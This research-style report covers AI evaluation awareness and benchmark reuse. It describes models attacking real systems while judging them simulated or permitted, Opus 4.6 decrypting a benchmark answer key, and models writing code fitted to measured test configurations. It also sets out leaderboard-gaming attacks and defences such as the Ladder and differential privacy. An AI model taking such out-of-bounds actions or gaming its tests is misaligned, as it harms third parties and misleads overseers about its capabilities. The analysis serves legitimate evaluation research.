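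Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the simulation. It later weakened that claim because it had relied on what the models said they believed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident, one output at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

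Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with evidence added to the transcript that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took out-of-bounds actions about 45% of the time, much as before. An explicit statement that the connection led to the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route. The model's stated belief was therefore a poor guide to what it would do. It seems to have favoured whichever interpretation let it continue, although the edited transcripts also contained a lot of its own earlier activity, which could have led it to carry on.

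Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. In edited transcripts, the model's behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission. More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect (the model kept interacting with the company's systems in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before). A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a forceful instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

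In simulations based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only in runs where they stated that the environment was fake. They were correct, and the automated tester was actively trying to provoke them, so these rates don't predict behaviour in real use. But even occasionally mistaking a real situation for a simulation could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time when it thinks it is in a simulation and 1% of the time otherwise, and it mistakes 5% of real situations for simulations. It will misbehave in about 2.5% of real situations, and more than half of those cases will come from the mistake.

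### Using recognition to find the answers

Recognising a capability test can also raise a model's score on it. This happened when Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp and, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), decrypted the answers. The model's values or caution didn't need to change, because knowing the test's name gave it something useful to search for.

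Anthropic rechecked the runs in which several copies of the model worked together and found 11 unintended solutions, some of which may not have involved recognising the test. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model solved eight of the 11 properly. The overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Is there one thing to steer?

Steering assumes that a model internally represents being in a test, and that this representation influences its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues argue that evaluation awareness is several loosely connected abilities. They compared six measures across their 37 models, including how well each model distinguished test transcripts from others, how well a probe could read that distinction from its activations, and how much its compliance changed with the framing of a request. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures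 was statistically significant. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to change their behaviour less when the framing changed (a correlation of −0.79, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

That result counts against the assumption that a more aware model will game its tests more. Model size doesn't explain it, and it also holds among models trained to follow instructions. The other 14 results don't show that the measures are unrelated, because with about 35 models a correlation weaker than roughly 0.33 wouldn't reach significance, and noisy measures make real correlations look smaller. Some of the models were also recognising formats more than tests. When the researchers used prompts whose format and purpose varied independently, the best AUROC fell from 0.714 to 0.622.

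*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) found a similar separation between what models represent and what they write in six open-weight models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. A probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark questions showed no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the models it was no better than with a random direction.

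Yet steering models towards "evaluation" did make them mention it. On a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test), the largest average increase was about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Amplifying a representation can therefore influence what a model writes, even if the representation's natural variation has little visible effect. Heidari and colleagues steered only four models and didn't measure safety behaviour, so their results don't show that the models would have acted differently.

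### Steering as a remedy

Evaluators could use steering to run tests as well as to study them. They would keep the artificial scenario and suppress the model's recognition that it is a test, which would take much less work than building a scenario realistic enough to fool the model. According to Heidari and colleagues, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that altering activations can weaken evaluation-aware behaviour and make a model's outputs more like those in deployment.

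The main difficulty is that steering may change more than whether the model recognises a test. A direction found by comparing "fictional" with "real" could also carry some of what the model uses to judge right and wrong. Anthropic considers this unlikely for its directions, because the prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Strong steering also makes models produce unusable output. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some of the settings Heidari and colleagues tried. Anthropic chose its steering strengths by trial and error, discarded garbled transcripts, and had to use weaker steering in long conversations.

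Evaluators also can't easily tell when steering has worked. A model that makes fewer remarks about testing could be less aware of it, or just less willing to mention it. A reader raised this objection to the Opus 4.5 commentary, which had suggested that testers should reduce the remarks to zero. The author replied that directions taken from contrasting prompts probably affect spoken and unspoken awareness together, since they don't come from examples of models talking about tests. That is plausible, but the weak link the six-model study found between probes and remarks is a reason for doubt.

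The author also suggested steering at many layers and strengths, and expecting the model to do nothing egregiously bad at any of them. This makes steering a useful stress test. If a model misbehaves under suppression but not under random steering, its good results in ordinary tests deserve less trust. The misbehaviour rate under steering doesn't estimate the rate in real use, though, because users get the model without steering and give it different tasks. Outside testers usually can't run the experiment on closed models. Anthropic concluded that even a perfect understanding of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough, and that testers also need to observe the model in fully realistic situations.

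## How much does a test give away each time it is scored?

A developer can learn about a hidden test without seeing its questions, because every score depends on the hidden answers. How much the developer can gain depends mainly on how much feedback the evaluator returns and how many items the test contains.

### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack on machine-learning competitions, which rank teams on a public leaderboard by their scores on hidden answers. Suppose every answer is yes or no. The attacker, who knows nothing about the subject, does the following:

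1. Submit *k* sets of random answers.
2. Keep each set that scores at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority vote of the sets kept, and submit the result.

Random answers to *n* questions score 50% on average, but each score varies by roughly 1/√*n* through luck. In a set that scored above 50%, each answer is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Taking the majority vote on each question across these sets combines their slight advantages. After *k* random sets have been scored, the majority answers score above 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*).

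With 500 questions, luck typically moves the score of a random set of answers by about 2 percentage points, and the sets that beat 50% average nearly 52%. If the attacker submits 100 sets and combines the 50 or so that qualify, the result scores about 60% on the test, though it would still score 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The leaderboard score kept improving with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted. Rounding the scores to five decimal places, as the competition platform Kaggle did, made no difference. The attack works as long as scores are accurate to within about 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

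Ordinary, honest development can have an effect similar to submitting random answers. If a team tries a hundred small changes and combines those that raised the score, some of them will have no real effect and will have raised the score on this test only by luck.

### A limit for every strategy

An evaluator would want to know the worst that any strategy could do, including strategies nobody has thought of. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) derives a limit on this from a standard argument that Blum and Hardt also used.

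Suppose the evaluator answers each submission with one bit, such as whether it beat the best model so far. The developer has one possible first submission, two possible second submissions depending on the answer, four possible third submissions, and so on. These possibilities form a tree that, with *k* bits of feedback, contains at most 2^(*k*+1) models, including the one the developer started with.

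The developer will follow only one path through the tree, and the test determines which. But the developer's strategy determines the whole tree before the evaluator draws any test items, so each model in it is independent of the test. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any given model's score on *N* random items exceeds its true average by more than *r*, measured as a fraction of the score range, is at most e^(−2*Nr*²).

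Adding up this probability for every model in the tree, a step known as a union bound, gives at most 2^(*k*+1) × e^(−2*Nr*²). Setting this equal to a small acceptable risk β and solving for *r* gives:

*r* = √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*) )

With probability at least 1 − β, no model that the developer submits scores more than *r* above its true average.

With 500 test items, 100 one-bit answers and 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the numerator is 101 × 0.693 + 3.0, or about 73. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.27. A model that scores 80% could therefore have a true average as low as 53%. Without any feedback, the same formula gives 0.06.

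The upper limit of 0.27 is not absurdly high. The guessing attack, which also uses only one bit per submission (whether the score reached 50%), gains about 0.10 with 100 submissions on 500 items.

More detailed feedback raises the ceiling quickly. The exact number of correct answers out of 500 carries about nine bits, and a hundred such scores raise the ceiling to 0.79, which is too high to guarantee much. Keeping the ceiling to 0.05 with 100 one-bit answers would take about 14,600 items. The guarantee also requires the evaluator to draw items at random from the kind of work that matters, and it doesn't cover information that gets out in other ways, such as when a question leaks.

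### Programs that fit the test

Gallego also studied what AI models do when they can revise a program to raise its score. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote small programs for graphics processors, for ten scientific tasks and twelve cryptographic ones. In each round, a model saw the best program so far and feedback on the last attempt, then wrote a revision. An automatic loop kept the revision if it scored higher. Scores were based on speed, measured on a few configurations, usually three, such as different input sizes. A program with any wrong output scored zero.

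After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winning program on a hidden configuration that the search had never measured. The instructions required programs to work for configurations in general, and nobody asked the models to cheat.

In 53 of the 65 completed runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the hidden configuration, where the program either gave wrong answers or ran less than 5% faster than the original.

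| What went wrong | Cases among the 16 | Example | Speed-up when measured | Speed-up when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code only for the measured configurations | 9 | Opus 4.7 on a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong answers from code that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on a table-lookup proof | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
| A method that suits only the measured data's statistics | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on sorting points into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
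| Special code for a hidden configuration that the task description disclosed | None (4 passed) | GPT-5.5 on a lattice cryptography task | 3.92× | 4.08× |
| No fault, because the hardware was already at its limit | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on a number transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the first example, every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that degree, which it called "the benchmark case", and left slower general code for all other degrees. The hidden configuration used degree 3, so its new program ran slower there than the one it had started with.

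Some shortcuts are much harder to spot. In another task, Opus rewrote a shared routine in a way that doubled the program's speed when the routine appeared three times. The hidden configuration used it 15 times, which exhausted the processor's fastest memory and cut the speed to a third of the original. The model's reasoning never mentioned the hidden configuration, and the code contained no check for the benchmark, so searching it for suspicious conditions would have missed the shortcut.

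The bucket example had no such check either. Gemini's method worked well when the data was spread evenly, as it was in every measured configuration. Almost all of the speed-up disappeared on the hidden data, which was heavily concentrated in a few buckets.

The 30% includes the two harmless cases and excludes four programs that passed because they contained code for the disclosed configuration, so it isn't a rate of cheating. The categories also involve judgement, as an AI auditor assigned them and a second one, working independently, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Each model made only one full attempt at each task. When Gallego repeated three of the Opus runs, the degree-2 task produced almost the same slowdown through a different shortcut, but the win with the shared routine didn't recur.

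The models also received much more than a score. They were told which configurations were measured and the timing for each, so they didn't have to infer anything about the test. With three configurations and this much feedback, the tree argument gives a ceiling of almost 15 times the whole score range, so it guarantees nothing. We therefore can't infer much from the experiment about a benchmark with thousands of hidden questions. It does show that a search can produce test-specific programs without any instruction to game the test, because the loop keeps whatever scores best. Most of the wins were real, though. For example, one GPT-5.5 program was still 27 times faster when the hidden configuration used a different number system.

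### Removing the disclosed details

Three task descriptions had disclosed the hidden configuration by mistake. To measure the effect, Gallego had all three models attempt these tasks again, once with the original descriptions and once with the disclosed details removed.

With the original descriptions, four of the nine winning programs contained special code for the hidden configuration because the description had disclosed it. Once those details were removed, none of the four did. But the number of programs that passed the hidden check rose from seven to eight, so the leak was unnecessary in most cases.

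The exception was GPT-5.5's program for the lattice cryptography task. The version written with the disclosure ran 2.31 times as fast as the original on the hidden configuration, and the version written without it ran only 0.68 times as fast. Gallego concludes that the leak had concealed a failure to generalise. The code supports this, because the second version was tuned only for the measured setting. The speeds alone are weaker evidence, because differences this large can arise between single runs. On the same task, Gemini's program went from 0.54 to 2.17 times the original speed when the details were removed, although Gemini had written no special code in either run.

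Removing the details didn't always keep the configuration secret. In a task about hash chains, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the hidden 32-byte size, which is a standard size in published cryptography. This did no harm, because the model had optimised the other sizes as well.

### Hiding works only for what is hard to guess

Gallego constructed an attack that comes close to the ceiling from the tree argument, which proves that the ceiling can't be lowered much. Suppose every test item belongs to one of *m* equally common groups, and a program can recognise an item's group and score higher or lower on it by σ. The attacker pairs the groups. For each pair, it submits a program that does better on one group and worse on the other, and asks whether this program beats a neutral one. From the answer, the attacker learns which group happens to have more items in the test.

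After *m*/2 answers, the attacker builds a program that does better on the larger group in each pair and worse on the smaller one. Its true average doesn't change, because the groups are equally common outside the test. Its expected score on the test rises by at least (σ/8) × √(*m*/*N*), if *m* is at most *N*/4. With 48 items, 12 groups and the largest possible σ, six one-bit answers guarantee an average gain of about 3 points out of 100. In simulation the gain was 14 points.

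The attack depends on recognising groups of items, so Gallego considered programs that can only name particular values, as in "if the setting is 3329, use the fast code". If such a program names *L* values and the most likely value has probability μ, the expected overstatement is at most 2σ*L* × √(μ/*N*).

What the evaluator hides therefore matters. The lattice task has a setting called the modulus, and published standards use only a handful of values for it. A program can include code for all of them, so keeping the chosen value secret protects very little. The evaluator could instead hide an input size drawn from about 100,000 possibilities. In Gallego's example, with 2,048 test items and 128 named values, this limits the overstatement to 0.018σ, whereas simulated attacks gained about 0.14σ when the values were guessable.

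Drawing from a long list doesn't stop every shortcut. A program can sort values into ranges without naming any of them. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, this produced about 47 times as much overstatement as naming individual values. A long list also doesn't help with methods that suit the measured data's statistics, like Gemini's buckets. The evaluator can catch those only by running the program on a different kind of data.

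### Why old benchmarks held up

Large studies have found that reusing a test set inflates scores much less than earlier work suggested. If a hundred submissions can add 10 points to a score, benchmarks that researchers have reused for years should be worthless by now. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which came before the larger studies, cited Kaggle as clear evidence of the problem, saying that scores on its reused test sets were frequently inflated.

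*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Teams saw their scores on the public part of the test throughout, while Kaggle used the other part only once, for the final ranking. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores rose together across submissions. In the remaining one, the test wasn't split at random. Even among the top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt, the two scores usually differed by less than one percentage point. Two more competitions had larger differences, one with a public test of 90 items and the other with data from seven people.

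Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They concluded that it fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old tests had been reused for years. If later models had improved by fitting the old tests, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, the models kept almost the same order, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

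Part of the explanation may be that people don't use scores as an attacker would. Blum and Hardt suggest that a developer who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the last one learns little about the test, much as if the leaderboard had limited the scores it reported. Having many possible answers to each question also helps. Feldman and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst possible score inflation shrinks as the number of answer categories grows, at least until there are very many submissions. ImageNet, for example, has a thousand categories and 50,000 test images.

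Newer experiments confirm that ordinary tuning does limited damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks and deliberately chose training settings by their test scores. Choosing among 30 settings this way raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by at most 2.8 points on any benchmark. In 35 of 40 cases the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The rankings barely changed when every model was tuned this way. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that over-optimising on validation data did no harm in about 60% of tuning runs, but did some harm in the other 40% or so.

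Fregonara and colleagues picked their settings at random. They acknowledge that using earlier scores to choose the next settings could inflate results more.

### When reuse does distort results

AI systems can now run that kind of search automatically, often on small tests. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a program's prompts and keeps the versions that score well. When the task was classifying banking queries, the final program scored 12.7 points higher on a 64-item validation set than on new data. With 256 items, the gap was 5.2 points. When the task was classifying questions, the gap fell from 4.5 points to zero.

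The smallest validation set had 16 items. Increasing it to 256 cut the overstatement of the gains by 28 points on one task and 15 on the other, but did not detectably increase the real gains.

How much a test gives away also depends on what the developer asks for. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested research agents built on Claude on eight datasets. When one agent had improved through repeated scoring, a 32-token prompt let another largely match its performance. This suggests that most of the improvement came from simple, general choices, since a prompt that short can't carry many details of a particular test. One-bit feedback also worked at least as well as full scores, so returning less information doesn't have to slow development.

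The same agents overfitted heavily when they had access to the validation data and instructions to maximise their performance on it at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, they did more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. Data the agents can access is easier to exploit than a hidden test, but the contrast shows how much the reassuring results depend on developers not trying to exploit the test.

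Unequal access to a test can distort a ranking more than reuse by everyone. When Fregonara and colleagues let one model at a time tune on the test while its competitors did not, 18 of 40 models overtook at least one competitor. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, gave some companies this kind of advantage, and Meta tried 27 private variants on it. Two identical copies of a model that Singh and colleagues submitted there scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If 27 equally good variants had the same margin, luck alone would make the highest scorer look about 20 points better than it was.

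Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best can bring improvement as well as luck. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less dependable, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on trusting their judgement.

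Companies whose models appear on Chatbot Arena can also collect users' prompts and train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. A new test built from the same source, like those Recht and colleagues made for images, would not reveal how narrow the gain is, because the model really has become better at that kind of prompt.

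## Can noise and restricted answers protect a test that is reused?

An evaluator who wants to reuse a test can add random noise to its scores or answer fewer of the developer's questions. Both methods have proofs that hold against any strategy, including a deliberate attack. But the proofs often apply only to tests with tens of thousands or even millions of items, and many AI evaluations have only a few hundred.

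### What differential privacy guarantees

Researchers developed differential privacy to publish statistics about groups of people without exposing anyone in them. In a test, each item takes the place of a person. Suppose an evaluator uses a partly random procedure *A* to compute an answer from a test *S*, and *S*′ is the same test with one item replaced. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of tests and every possible answer *y*,

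P[*A*(*S*) = *y*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*S*′) = *y*]

If ε is 0.1, replacing one item makes any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is 0, the answer doesn't depend on the test, so it is perfectly private but useless.

For example, an evaluator may want to publish whether a model passed each item without giving away any single result. For each item, the evaluator flips a coin and reports the true result if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the evaluator flips again and reports "pass" for heads and "fail" for tails. The evaluator therefore reports "pass" with probability 3/4 if the model passed the item and 1/4 if it failed. Each report is at most three times as likely for one true result as for the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Readers can't be sure of the result on any particular item, but those who know the procedure can estimate the overall pass rate. If the model passed 80% of the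 items, about 65% of the reports will say "pass", and readers can work back from 65% to 80%.

Protecting only the average takes much less noise, because replacing one of *n* items changes an average score by at most 1/*n*. The usual method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. Noise of typical size σ gives ε = 1/(σ*n*). Noise of about one percentage point therefore gives an ε of 0.01 on a test with 10,000 items and 0.2 on a test with 500.

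Under differential privacy, the privacy losses from reusing a test add up, so a hundred of these scores have a total ε of 1 on the larger test and 20 on the smaller one. Since e^20 is about 485 million, the second guarantee is worthless. Under a looser definition, which lets the guarantee fail with a small probability δ, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. Later processing can't undo the protection. A developer can combine the private scores, plot them or use them to choose the next model without any further loss of privacy, because none of this work uses the test again.

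### Why private answers prevent overfitting

The second property means that the developer's next model is itself the output of a private procedure. Now replace one test item with a new one from the same source. The developer would have chosen almost the same model, with almost the same probabilities, so the model can't do much better on the original item than on the new one. Averaging over all the items gives:

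expected score on the test ≤ e^ε × expected score on new items

If ε is 0.05 and the model gets 80% of new items right on average, its expected score on the test is at most 84.1%.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* proved the stronger result that the test score is close to the true average with high probability, not just in expectation. Developers can therefore treat a private test almost as if the evaluator had drawn its items after the developers made all their decisions. With independent noise on every answer, the test also only has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of adaptive questions, instead of in proportion to that number as it does with exact scores.

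### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to spend privacy only when a developer has overfitted. It uses a visible training set and a hidden holdout set. The evaluator fixes a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*. The developer then asks for the average of anything that ranges from 0 to 1, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm works like this:

1. Add random noise to the threshold before the first question, so that nobody can find out exactly where it lies.
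2. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise, compute the average on both sets and compare the difference with the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise.
4. If the difference is smaller, return the training average.
5. If it is larger, return the holdout average with noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

With a threshold of 4 points, a developer whose model scores 85% on the training set and 84% on the holdout set will usually get the answer 85%. They could already compute that number, so they learn only that the two scores are close. If the model scores 95% and 84%, the developer gets an answer near 84% and uses up one unit of the budget. The budget therefore limits how often a developer can overfit, but they can ask far more questions than that.

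Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 numerical attributes. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. When the analyst reused the holdout set in the ordinary way, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the size of the threshold. An attribute's correlations in the two sets seldom differed by that much, so the analyst mostly got back training values and learned little about chance patterns in the holdout set. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a real but weak link to the label, and the analyst still found a good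 classifier using Thresholdout.

These experiments used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, and a different type of noise, so they illustrate the method without testing its guarantee. For the guarantee, the holdout set needs at least this many items:

*n* ≥ max( 2*B*/(στ), ln(6/β)/τ² )

Here τ is the largest acceptable difference between the holdout average and the true average, and β is the acceptable risk of exceeding it on any one question. With a budget of 10, noise of 0.01, τ = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the first term is 20/0.0005 = 40,000 and the second is about 1,900. The test therefore needs 40,000 items, almost entirely because of the budget.

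This still covers only the holdout average, one question at a time. Guaranteeing that every published answer is within 5 points requires much less noise, which weakens privacy. By the main theorem of Dwork and colleagues, answering 100 questions with the same budget and 95% confidence would take about 55 million items. An evaluator could get the same guarantee by splitting about 166,000 items into 100 separate tests and using each test once. With these settings, Thresholdout needs fewer items than splitting only when there are more than about 32,000 questions.

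Dwork and colleagues also proposed SparseValidate, which needs no noise. The developer can ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout set, such as whether a model has failed to reach 80%, and the evaluator stops after a fixed number of failures. With limits of 1,000 questions and three failures, there are only about 166 million possible histories of answers, compared with 2^1000 if every answer could go either way. At a tolerance of 5 points, about 3,800 extra items compensate for that many histories. SparseValidate therefore needs far fewer extra items than the noisy method, but a developer whose model fails learns only that it failed and gets no corrected score.

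### The Ladder

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* cites proofs by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about *n*² adaptive questions about *n* items, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. For 500 items, the limit is very roughly 250,000 questions, which an automated search could reach. The proofs concern an adversary who knows the distribution the data came from, so the limit may never affect ordinary developers. Algorithms that take exponentially long to run can also exceed it.

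Blum and Hardt avoided the limit by answering an easier question. A leaderboard has to be right only about the best model so far, so their algorithm, the Ladder, ignores most submissions:

1. Compute the new submission's score without showing it.
2. If it beats the published record by more than a margin η, publish it as the new record, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the old record again.

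With a margin of one percentage point, there can be only about 100 records, however many models a developer submits. This keeps the number of possible histories small, as in SparseValidate. Blum and Hardt proved that after *k* submissions, the published record has an error at most proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Under the guessing attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with √(*k*/*n*). On a test of 4,000 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%. No method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log *k*/*n*), even if the developer fixes every model in advance.

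A good margin is hard to choose in practice, so Blum and Hardt added a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. It requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They tested this version on 4,000 random labels with a modified guessing attack that combined only the submissions that set records. The Ladder's score rose no higher than the best score expected by chance among the random guesses submitted. Even without a margin, a thousand random submissions set only about seven records on average, so the attacker had very little to combine.

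They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. In the top ten, two entries swapped places in the final ranking and three changed places in the public one, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The competition had shown little overfitting, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm but can't show much benefit. The participants had also chosen their submissions after seeing Kaggle's scores, and might have submitted different models if they had seen the Ladder's.

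*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* used a stricter version of the Ladder, which gave research agents only one bit of feedback on each model, whether it had set a record. Each run allowed at most 50 submissions and seven records, which can fall in about 14 million patterns. For five classification tasks with 5,000 to 50,000 validation items, this gave 95% margins of error between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points. The agents' validation scores differed from their scores on separate data by at most 1.9 points, always within the margin. Since the agents also lost no performance, this is the best evidence that a restricted leaderboard can work for AI development.

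### Ways around the Ladder

The Ladder's bound assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) extends the bound to a participant with *M* accounts and finds that the error can grow in proportion to the cube root of *M* log *k*/*n*. A participant who opens a new account for every submission has no previous score to beat, so the Ladder publishes every score and gives no protection. A company that can enter many variants of a model under separate names, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, has much the same advantage.

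The cube root also means that greater accuracy requires far more items. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Zheng calculates that a leaderboard accurate to 0.1 needs 1,000 items and one accurate to 0.01 needs a million. With them included, the bound requires more than ten million items for 100 submissions from a single account.

Zheng also broke the version that sets its own margin. The attacker submits a list of answers that is half 1s and half 0s, then swaps one 1 with one 0 in each new submission. If the swap corrects both answers, the score rises by 2/*n*. The two submissions are otherwise identical, so the standard error of their difference is about 1.4/*n*. The gain is larger than that, so the Ladder treats it as a real improvement and publishes it. A fixed margin of one percentage point would block this attack on any test with more than 200 items.

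Small tests are vulnerable even to slower attacks. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues simulated 120 samples with 1,000 features that had no real link to the outcome, and put about a third of the samples in the leaderboard set. The attacker submitted a model for each feature, kept the last feature to set a record, and then tried adding each remaining feature to it. After ten rounds, the leaderboard error was about 0.4, but the expected error on new data was close to 1, which is no better than always predicting the average. The researchers proposed publishing the average score over random resamples of the test instead of the actual score, which reduced the overfitting.

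The guessing attack fails against the Ladder because random guesses soon stop setting records. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found that an attacker who knows the answers to some easy items can get around this by answering them wrong at first, then correcting a few before each new guess. Every guess then has a chance to set a record, and the attacker can later combine the successful ones.

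Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, uses differential privacy. It adds noise both when it compares a submission with the record and when it publishes a new record. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the proven bound on the error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−0.4) instead of *n*^(−1/3). By the same rough calculation as before, a precision of 0.01 would take 100,000 items instead of a million.

In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n*, where *n* is the number of test items, mostly neutralised the attack. That is 3 percentage points for a test with 10,000 items. With 500 items it is 13 points, enough to hide the difference between many competing models.

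### Tests that report several scores

AI evaluations often report separate scores for different tasks, and users may care about different tasks. Each way of weighting the tasks produces its own ranking, so a model that isn't the best overall can still set a record in some ranking and get its developer more feedback.

Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can remove most of the Ladder's advantage. With any fixed number of criteria, the test needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is proportional to that logarithm, however, the test has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as it would if the evaluator answered every question. This is true even if the evaluator names only an approximate winner for each weighting.

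Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends each question to one of two existing models, and the attacker made these assignments at random. The attacker received one of two kinds of restricted feedback: the overall score of each new record holder, or the task scores of any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. After up to 32,768 submissions (2,048 for LiveBench), the attacker used a majority vote to combine the routers that had earned feedback into a final router. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

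| Benchmark | False winners, overall score only | False winners, task scores | Error in published scores, overall score only | Error in published scores, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% | 7.2 points | 10.5 points |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% | 3.5 points | 11.9 points |

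The percentages are shares of 250 trials. In nine trials out of ten, errors were no larger than those in the table. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions. Requiring a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities cut the false winners to 8.4% with overall scores, but only to 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins helped more but hid some real improvements.

An evaluator would probably notice someone submitting 32,768 random routers. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. The reassuring studies of old benchmarks can't answer that question, because they mostly looked at tests with a single score. Allouah and Duchi's defence, the Frontier Ladder, releases a model's task scores, with noise, only if the model clearly improves on the best result under some weighting of those scores. Its guarantee still needs a test whose size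 grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until the square-root method can work with a smaller test.

### Why evaluators rarely use these methods

No AI evaluator appears to have announced that it uses Thresholdout, the Ladder or differentially private scores on a live test. The size requirements are probably a large part of the reason. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) found that the worst-case bounds beat splitting the data only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large, which they call a major obstacle to practical use.

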